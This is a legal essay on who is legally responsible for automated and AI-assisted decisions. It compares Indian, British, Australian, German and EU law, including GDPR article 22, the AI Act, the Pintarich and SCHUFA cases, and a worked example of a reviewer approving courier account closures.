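A program can't be a minister, but ministries already use programs to write letters and calculate benefits in ministers' names. Whether the output has the same legal force as the office-holder's own decision depends on who holds the power and what the law expects of that person. Most of the rules come from administrative law, which binds public authorities such as a Home Secretary or a Grievance Appellate Committee. A private platform's grievance officer owes users only what the IT Rules require.

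### Powers that belong to one office-holder

If a statute gives a power to a particular person, they normally can't delegate it without legal authority. The legislature may have chosen them for their rank or expertise, and it expects to know whom to hold responsible. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, warned that improper delegation may let the designated person "shuffle off" responsibility.

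No minister could personally take every decision that statutes assign to ministers, so the courts let officials act in the minister's name. This is the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case about the wartime requisition of a food company's factory. A civil servant had made the order, and the Court of Appeal accepted it because the minister answers to Parliament for what the department does. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the law doesn't treat this as delegation. India's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *A. Sanjeevi Naidu v. State of Madras* (1970), holding that a Secretary who acts under the government's rules of business acts for the government and is not its delegate.

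The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The question, set out in *Held to account* (Parpworth, 2020), was whether the Secretary of State had to consider the detention order personally or a junior minister could make it. The court held that the Secretary of State had to consider it personally, so the detention was unlawful.

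According to Daly's *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, a statute can also displace the principle by requiring the minister to act personally. In *Davis*, decided by the High Court of Australia in 2023, only the immigration minister could overturn certain visa refusals in the public interest, but the minister had told officials to pass on only requests with "unique or exceptional circumstances". The court held that officials who rejected the other requests were in effect judging the public interest themselves, which they had no power to do. A program that discarded weak requests before the minister saw them would presumably have the same defect.

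It is unclear whether the Carltona principle covers software. Sales said that nobody can assume it does, and that a statute allowing delegation to a human official may not allow "delegation" to an automated system. Most legislators never considered the question. Another reason for doubt is that a civil servant can notice that a case is odd and ask a superior about it, and the department can discipline one who is careless.

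The opposing argument is that a minister controls a department's software at least as closely as they control its junior staff, and can answer to Parliament for both. The courts have already relaxed the rule against delegation considerably. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, says the rule has become a permissive doctrine that allows significant delegation within government, and questions whether it still suits decisions made by algorithms.

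Much depends on whether the program helps the decision-maker or replaces them. An officer who uses a calculator to work out a pension has still decided the claim. Sales saw little difficulty where software helps an official who actively decides each case. He thought legal power was doubtful where nobody takes part in individual cases, even if someone supervises the whole system.

### Application of mind

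Indian courts ask whether the right person actually considered the case. Three Supreme Court decisions, none involving a computer, show how an official can fail this test.

In *Commissioner of Police v. Gordhandas Bhanji* (1951), Bombay's police commissioner had given Bhanji permission to build a cinema. He later wrote that the government had directed him to tell Bhanji that the permission was cancelled. Only the commissioner could cancel it, but the court held that he had merely passed on the government's decision. His later affidavit suggested that the decision was his own, but the court said that it must read a public order by its own words, not by the officer's later explanation of what he had in mind.

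*Jagannath Misra v. State of Orissa*, from the mid-1960s, concerned a detention order that listed six grounds, joined by "or", in the wording of the statutory rules. The minister who had approved the detention mentioned only two of them in his affidavit. The court took the mismatch as a sign that he had not applied his mind, and freed the prisoner. The Madras High Court reasoned similarly about a wiretap order in 2025.

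In *Anirudhsinhji Jadeja v. State of Gujarat* (1995), an anti-terrorism law required a district police chief's approval before the police could record a case. The chief asked the state government for permission instead of deciding for himself. The court held that he had given up his discretion, even though the officials he consulted were senior to him.

An officer who approves whatever a risk score recommends resembles the Bombay commissioner, and one who signs a machine-written paragraph unread resembles the Orissa minister. Neither comparison rules out software that prepares the file. Officials have always taken advice, and Sales points out that English courts allow this as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. He suggests that a human decision-maker using an automated system should be able to show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to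 change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

The related rule against "fettering" a discretion forbids an official to follow a policy so rigidly that they don't consider unusual cases. A simple program that applies fixed criteria does this unless someone handles the exceptions. Sales also said that AI, at least in November 2025, was not well adapted to judging matters such as whether a person is of good character. That objection will lose force as models improve. A current language model can read a long letter about someone's unusual circumstances and respond to its details, which a decision tree cannot do. But the objection that the legislature gave the discretion to somebody else does not depend on the program's quality.

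### The tax order that cited three imaginary judgments

In October 2025 the Bombay High Court applied these ideas to a case that probably involved AI. KMG Wires, a manufacturer, had declared an income of ₹3.09 crore (30.9 million rupees). The National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses taxpayers without meeting them, put it at ₹27.91 crore.

Two additions account for the whole difference. According to the court's order, reproduced in Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025), the assessing officer disallowed ₹2.16 crore of purchases on the ground that a supplier had not answered a notice, but the supplier had sent a reply of about a hundred pages on 8 March, nearly three weeks before the assessment. The officer also added ₹22.66 crore for loans from the company's directors and justified the calculation with three judgments that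 do not exist.

The judges quashed the assessment. They wrote that officials who exercise quasi-judicial functions must not "blindly" rely on results produced by AI and must check them first. A news agency report in ThePrint described the cited judgments as AI-generated, but the court made no finding about their source and said the officer had to explain it. The ruling doesn't depend on their source, because an officer who copied a false citation from a colleague would have failed in the same way.

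The tax department had already tried to repair the order by issuing a correction and apologising for overlooking the supplier's reply. The court still made the officer start again, with a fresh notice, a personal hearing, a reasoned order and at least seven days' warning of any judgment he meant to cite. Software could have prevented both mistakes, since a program can easily find an unread attachment or look up a citation. The law didn't stop the officer from using such a program, but it made him responsible for the result.

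Courts have been stricter with their own judges. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court issued a policy that bars judges in the state's district courts from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment "under any circumstances", according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. NDTV reports that the policy allows AI only as an assistive tool under human supervision. The distinction between assisting a judge and arriving at a finding may be hard to enforce, because a summary that leaves out a witness can influence a finding as much as a draft judgment can, and the judge may not notice the omission.

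The Gujarat High Court's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration* makes anyone who signs AI-generated material solely responsible for it, and the signer cannot blame the tool for an error. It also requires assistants to tell the judge when they have used AI. The policy governs courts and does not bind a ministry or a Grievance Appellate Committee.

### The letter that was not a decision

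Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed A$1,156,787.72 in November 2014, of which about A$821,000 was tax and the rest was interest for paying late. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to both men, typed some details into a template system and caused a letter to go out on 8 December.

In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. If the letter settled the account, it saved him nearly A$318,000. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

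The officer had never read the letter. He testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around" and that the sentence about interest should not have been there. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* reports that the system did not let him change the text or the interest calculation. He also wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest, so he had not considered the request.

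In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the taxpayer by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that the letter naturally meant what he thought it meant. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it, and nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed. They admitted that this might seem unfair, and thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

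Justice Kerr agreed with them about what the letter meant but rejected almost all the rest of their reasoning. He thought a court should ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. The officer had the authority, was doing his job and had meant to send a letter. If he had dictated it and signed a faulty transcript without checking, nobody would let the tax office disown it. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines increasingly decide without human thought. He also doubted that such cases would be rare.

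In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). The view of the two majority judges therefore stands, although they accepted that their test may not suit every legal question.

Kerr seems to have the better argument on fairness, because only the tax office could have prevented the mistake. The majority's test also creates a risk for governments. If a letter granting a benefit is not a decision because nobody thought about it, then a fully automated refusal may not be one either, unless a statute provides otherwise. An agency might have sent thousands of demands with no legal force.

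An Indian court might well prefer Kerr's approach, since the Supreme Court refused in *Bhanji* to let an official explain away the words of his own order. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the Bombay commissioner wanted his order upheld, while the Australian tax office wanted to avoid being bound by one.

### Statutes that make the output count

A legislature can remove most of this uncertainty in a sentence or two. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, if one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for its operation. That officer does not have to see individual claims. The section does not expressly exclude decisions that need judgement.

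Australian statutes usually treat a computer program's output as the official's decision. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, the department's head may arrange for programs to make decisions, and each decision is legally the head's. Kerr cited a similar provision in the law on registering business names.

The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, makes this the standard approach. Legislation must expressly authorise any system that makes administrative decisions under it, and must nominate someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or agency head. Departments must get legal advice before they ask for a clause covering decisions that involve discretion or evaluation, such as whether a person is "fit and proper" to hold a licence.

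Such a provision settles only who made the decision, which can still be wrong. Section 6A was already in force when the Australian government started Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed welfare debts from people by averaging their annual income over the year. Their entitlement depended on what they had actually earned each fortnight, so the method produced false debts. Member of parliament Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 450,000 people were wrongly assessed as owing money. In July 2023 a royal commission found the scheme unlawful and recommended a general law on automated decisions.

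Australia still doesn't have that law. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). On 7 September Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support it and said its own consultations were continuing.

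In August 2026, parliament passed a law that allows automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for about 774,000 people with disabilities. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists automated administrative decisions among the bill's main changes. Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* quotes the bill as covering the exercise of a discretion, an evaluative judgement and "a state of mind being formed". The last phrase seems to respond to *Pintarich*. The majority in that case required a mental process, and the bill lets a program supply the legal equivalent.

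Critics at the University of Technology Sydney objected that the power was too broad. UTS (2026) pointed out that a program could decide a person's support needs and access to funding, which are questions with no single right answer, and that the bill let the government decide what the required guidance would contain. Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the same university, acknowledged some minor safeguards on notice and transparency but thought that the bill weakened more basic protections. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), a critical article in an independent outlet, reports that the version parliament passed still gives a program the power to make decisions.

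Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or latitude of assessment. A program may therefore calculate a fee from a fixed tariff, but it may not decide whether to order the demolition of an illegal building, because the authority has a choice, or mark an oral examination, because the law gives the examiner latitude.

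The German tax code has its own rule, under which the tax office can assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Taxpayers have some control over this, because writing an explanation in the field provided for that purpose creates such a reason. A rule like this would have helped KMG Wires if the official had then read the explanation.

### Automated messages under India's IT Act

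India's Information Technology Act contains no general provision that treats a program's output as an official's decision. Sections 11 and 12 deal with who sent an electronic message and whether it arrived.

Section 11 attributes an electronic record to its "originator" if it was sent by the originator personally, by an authorised person, or by a system programmed by or for the originator to operate automatically. Under section 12, unless the sender has stipulated a particular form, the recipient can acknowledge a message by any communication, "automated or otherwise", or by conduct that shows the message has arrived.

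The Act's definitions of sender and recipient exclude intermediaries, but a company is an intermediary only for records that it handles on someone else's behalf. When a user complains to Instagram about Instagram, the company is the recipient of that message, and both sections can apply.

Meera, the sari seller in Delhi whose Instagram account the company's software closed, emails the grievance officer at eleven at night and receives a ticket number two seconds later. Section 12 treats the automatic reply as an acknowledgement, so the company has a strong argument that it has met the twenty-four-hour limit in the IT Rules. In theory, Meera could avoid Section 12's default by stipulating a signed reply, but this probably wouldn't change the officer's duty under the rules.

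Two days later the system emails her a refusal. Section 11 attributes that message to the company, which can't avoid responsibility for it by blaming the software. Her thirty-day appeal period can start, and a court can hold the company to any reasons the email contains. But section 11 does not establish that anyone considered her complaint, and whether the refusal "resolves" it remains a question under the IT Rules.

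If Meera appeals and a program at the Grievance Appellate Committee writes and emails a second refusal, section 11 would also attribute that email to the government. The refusal would still be unlawful, because rule 3A gives the decision to the committee's members and none of them has made it. The same would apply to a takedown notice that a program sent under a Joint Secretary's name without the officer's knowledge.

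### Barriers a legislature could remove

| Barrier to automation | Where it comes from | Could an ordinary statute remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The power belongs to a named office-holder | The statute that grants it | Yes |
| A decision needs a mental process | Judges' reading of the statute | Yes |
| A program may not exercise discretion (Germany) | Section 35a | Largely, within constitutional limits |
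| The official must consider the individual case | Case law and, in India, the guarantee of equality | Only in part |
| The person affected must have a fair hearing | Case law and, in India, constitutional rights | Only in part |
| Judges decide court cases | The constitution, in India | No |

Rewording the law could remove the first two barriers. India's government could amend the IT Rules to let a program acknowledge complaints, and its parliament could copy the Australian formula for interception orders, though that change might not survive a court challenge. Australian drafters also have a constitutional reason to treat a program's output as an official's decision. The Constitution guarantees that people can ask the High Court to control the unlawful acts of a Commonwealth officer, and that right is easier to use when there is an officer to name.

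The position is different when a person could lose their liberty, livelihood or home. India's Supreme Court treats arbitrary state action as a breach of the equality guarantee in article 14 of the Constitution, and requires any procedure that takes away life or personal liberty to be fair. Parliament can't remove either requirement by declaring a program's output to be the Home Secretary's decision. It could perhaps show that the program treats people less arbitrarily than an overworked Home Secretary does. Article 14 doesn't mention a human decision-maker, and no Indian court appears to have decided whether fairness always requires one.

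Sales gave the strongest reasons for thinking that it sometimes does. A hearing informs the decision-maker, but it also lets a person feel listened to by another human being. Someone also has to be able to make an exception when the rules produce a cruel result, which he thought mattered most in areas such as welfare and social housing. A capable model could collect the information and might even propose the exception, but it can't replace the experience of being listened to by a human unless people come to feel that a machine has listened to them.

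Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that, in European public law, automated decisions can satisfy constitutional principles if the law specifies the system in detail, if someone reviews its output, or both. They also treat detailed reasons for decisions as central. On this view, a person need not make every decision, as long as the authority can explain and correct each one.

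Indian law leaves some room for such an arrangement. In *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978), the government impounded a journalist's passport without hearing her. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to a hearing but accepted that in urgent cases it could come promptly after the decision. A statute might therefore be upheld if it let a program act first in urgent cases and gave the person affected a quick hearing before an official. Such a statute would be much harder to defend if it covered wiretaps, because the target doesn't know about the order and can't ask for a hearing.

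Courts are the clearest case. India's Constitution requires Supreme Court judges to be citizens, so Parliament would have to amend it before a program could serve as one. The Kerala policy is easier to change because the High Court that issued it can withdraw it.

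## General rights to a human decision

European data protection law gives the person affected, such as a loan applicant or a suspended driver, a right to a human decision. Unlike the duties of a Home Secretary or a grievance officer, which come with the post, this right applies to certain kinds of decision, whoever has the power to make them. Any suitable employee can make or review the decision, and a different one can take the next case, so a company doesn't have to appoint an officer or publish anyone's name to respect the right.

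Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea of a right to a human decision to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive made this a general right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has kept it since May 2018.

### The elements of article 22

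Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies only if the decision meets both conditions. Automated processing expressly includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

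The first element is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, so firms that only supply scores could argue that their customers made the decisions.

Article 22 also applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". An employee who confirms every score without looking at the case doesn't take the decision outside the article.

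A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Closing an account very probably qualifies if someone uses it to earn a living, but may not if a teenager uses it to share jokes.

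The authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later agreed. The article describes a right, which could also mean that a company may automate freely until somebody objects. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, connects the prohibition with human dignity because the prohibition protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

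GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so a company can't rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. But they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to draw up the shortlist.

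A company that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. A fully automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

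These safeguards are of little use to someone who doesn't know how the company reached its result. Separate articles therefore entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rijo reports that the CJEU held in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the secret to the regulator or a court, which decides how much to disclose.

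### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave a bank a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information for the decision, which the bank made.

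The CJEU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. The case was the court's first chance to interpret article 22 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's main reason, a concern about "a lacuna in legal protection" if only the bank's step counted as a decision. The bank could say that an employee had made the decision, and would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but could say that it had decided nothing, which would leave OQ with no one to ask for an explanation.

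The ruling depends on how banks use the scores. According to the facts before the court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A bank that weighed the score against an applicant's salary and savings, and often lent despite a low score, would be in a different position. The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

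The judgment has consequences well beyond credit. A firm that sells fraud scores to delivery apps, or rankings of job applicants to employers, may legally be the decision-maker even though a customer's employee formally approves each decision.

### The reviewers at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the people who are supposed to check the software. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and those drivers lost much of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, notes that they had no personal contact with Uber about the deactivations.

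Uber said that employees had reviewed the software's findings before it deactivated any drivers, and the lower court accepted this. The appeal court disagreed on 4 April 2023, finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated, even though employees had taken part in them.

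The drivers asked for information and won it. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, so that drivers could reasonably challenge them, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, a drivers' union. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay the €584,000. The appeal court also rejected the companies' argument that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, as Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports. In practice, the ruling means that employers need evidence of what each reviewer did, because a court may not accept their account without it.

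In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824.99 million, on Uber, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by its French counterpart, CNIL. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights group in 2020. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. This case was simpler than the 2023 one because the authority did not have to judge the quality of a review.

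Uber will appeal. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. The company also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and covers only one year of the period from 2018 to 2022. DutchNews.nl (2026) paraphrases Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone, which differs slightly from the Reuters account. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension.

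### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced article 22 with articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

The test for human involvement is nearly the same as before but is now in the statute. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. An organisation may still make a significant decision that is solely automated, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with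 safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*).

After the change, a company in London can generally automate such a decision and wait for complaints, whereas one in Paris needs a legal ground first. Many people never complain, because they don't realise that software refused them or don't think a challenge is worth the trouble. But the British approach also lets a company automate decisions that software makes well and keep its staff for disputed cases.

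A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest.

The Act also lets ministers specify, by regulations that parliament must approve, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to declare a very light review sufficient. The same section sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody takes it.

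### What counts as meaningful involvement

The most detailed test is in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, and have the authority to change it. They should also consider the relevant data and have the training to understand the system's logic and limits.

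The ICO wants organisations to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. But if software flags attendance records, and a human resources manager looks at them and then decides to warn an employee for lateness, the manager has made the decision.

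Under the draft, an automatic result is a decision when the system evaluates someone, for example when a lettings platform analyses a tenant's payment behaviour and past ratings and then blocks a lease. A shop's till that accepts only the payment cards the shop chose in advance does not make a decision, because it only applies a rule that a person made.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes a manager whose software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. The same person using the same system can therefore make some decisions with meaningful involvement and others without it.

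Most of the employers the regulator spoke to thought their software only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that many of them were letting it decide. Those employers may continue if they offer the safeguards, or they can have someone properly consider every candidate.

The ICO distinguishes this involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from the human *intervention* a person can request afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) lets any suitably qualified person carry out the later review. That person must see all the data the system used, along with anything new the complainant sends. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

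All of this is still a draft. The ICO has scheduled the final version for winter 2026, and in mid-November it still described that version as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date for the code.

### The European Commission's proposal

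In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would say when a company may rely on a solely automated decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. The three exceptions would remain. The important change is to the contract exception, under which an automated decision could count as "necessary" even if a person could have made it.

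That change would remove the main obstacle for a lender or a delivery app, which now has to explain why an employee couldn't do the job. The Commission presented the change as a clarification. The EU would still be stricter than Britain, because a company would need one of the three grounds before automating a decision.

The European Parliament and the member states must both agree to the proposal, and they do not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. The original article 22 therefore still applies.

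### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves as well as the decisions made with them. Its human oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

Article 14 mainly applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some of these measures will be part of the software, such as a stop button or a display of the reasons for a score. The provider may leave others to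 the customer, such as a second check on unusual cases.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Those people do not need a particular rank or nationality, and the deployer need not publish their names.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not generally require a person to approve each result. A bank could let a high-risk system refuse loans on its own while a trained employee watched the error rates, and still satisfy both articles. It would also have to comply with article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act.

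The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. For example, if a stadium camera matches a spectator to a list of banned fans, two such people must each confirm the match before he is removed.

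The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. This is a large gap, because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

These rules were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU institutions agreed in 2026 to amendments delaying them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

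### India's data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 contains no right to a human decision. The Srikrishna Committee, whose 2018 report began the drafting, considered a right to object to automated decisions but left it out of its bill.

The Act contains some weaker protections, most of which are due to apply from May 2027. An organisation that is likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. People can ask for a summary of their data, have mistakes corrected, and complain first to the organisation and then to the Data Protection Board. The largest or riskiest organisations must also check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

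A lending app might refuse a nurse in Chennai within seconds. If her record was mixed up with that of a defaulter of the same name, she can have it corrected and apply again. But if the data is right and the software penalized her heavily for, say, changing jobs twice in a year, the Act doesn't entitle her to an explanation or a human reviewer.

She has a stronger position if the state made the refusal, because she can rely on the constitutional guarantee of equality and the right to a fair hearing. A social network user can turn to the grievance officer and the appellate committee. In most other disputes with a private company, she would depend on her contract, consumer law or the rules for that industry.

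### Two hundred closures a day

Nadia works for a food delivery company with couriers in the EU, Britain and India. Software flags couriers who may have faked deliveries and recommends closing their accounts. She approves 200 closures a day, which gives her 144 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

Whether her involvement is meaningful depends on more than the number. In 144 seconds she could see that a courier's identity photograph shows a film star, but she could hardly compare a month of location records with customers' complaints, or hear the courier's side. What her screen shows also matters. She might see a name, a score and an "approve" button, and press it every time. Or the software might already have laid out the evidence, and she might read it, reject the weak cases and send the difficult ones to a colleague with more time.

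Article 22 applies in the first version because the closures are solely automated and cost couriers their income, so the company needs one of the three exceptions. It would struggle to show that full automation is necessary for its contracts when it already pays someone to review closures. If an outside firm supplies the score, that firm may also be making an automated decision, as SCHUFA was. In the second version, the company's decisions probably fall outside article 22, but if Nadia reads 40 files properly and clicks through the other 160, the article still covers those 160.

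In Britain the first version can be lawful if the company gives couriers the safeguards. This could save the company a good deal of money, because examining all 200 cases for twenty minutes each would keep more than eight people busy every day. If only a tenth of the couriers contested their closures, one person could review those at the same pace. But if the software had compared couriers' selfies with their identity photographs, the stricter rule for sensitive data would apply, because sensitive data includes biometric data used to identify someone.

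The AI Act will add duties from December 2027 because it treats software that helps end a working relationship as high-risk. The company will have to give the job to someone with the training and authority to overrule the software. The Act sets no maximum number of cases a day, but a court might take 144 seconds as a sign that Nadia lacked the necessary support. The same software would probably not be high-risk if it closed the accounts of customers who abused refunds.

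The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a more specific law, also protects couriers. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, and it has no exception for contracts or consent that would make the first version lawful.

In India the company could remove Nadia altogether without breaching the data protection law. It may still have duties under state laws. Karnataka, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires platforms to give gig workers reasons and notice before ending their engagement.

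| Law | Nadia presses "approve" every time | Nadia examines each file |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 22 | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Outside the article |
| UK articles 22A to 22D | Lawful with safeguards; stricter if the data is sensitive | Outside the safeguard rules |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably a breach if she lacks training, authority or support | Probably lawful |
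| EU Platform Work Directive, through national law | Unlawful | Lawful |
| India's data protection law | Lawful | Lawful |

A courier can't tell from the closure message whether Nadia decided the case herself or only approved the software's decision. In comments to the ICO, the American privacy group EPIC warned of a "simple loophole" in which a human presses a button while the software makes every decision that matters. The tests for meaningful involvement close that loophole in principle, but someone still has to prove what Nadia did.

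The GDPR requires the company to show that it complies. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload and logging each time they overrule the software, with their reasons. At 200 a day, Nadia would approve about 44,000 closures in a working year. A log with no refusals would look very bad, though it could also mean the software was nearly always right. The company could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to her queue and checking whether she stopped them before any courier lost an account.

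## Whether human review changes outcomes

Nadia's log can show that she opened every file before approving a closure, but not whether doing so helped the couriers. Requiring a person to check a machine's output reduces mistakes only if that person catches more errors than they introduce.

Suppose the delivery company's software recommends closing 10,000 courier accounts, and 300 of those recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who stops 60% of the wrong ones saves 180 honest couriers. If she also rejects 2% of the 9,700 correct recommendations, she keeps 194 cheats on the platform, and wrong decisions rise from 300 to 314.

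More generally, if e is the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct results that she wrongly reverses, review lowers the total number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. The company might want the review anyway, because it reduces wrongful closures from 300 to 120, and taking away an honest person's income is worse than letting a cheat make a few more deliveries.

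### Green's survey of 41 policies

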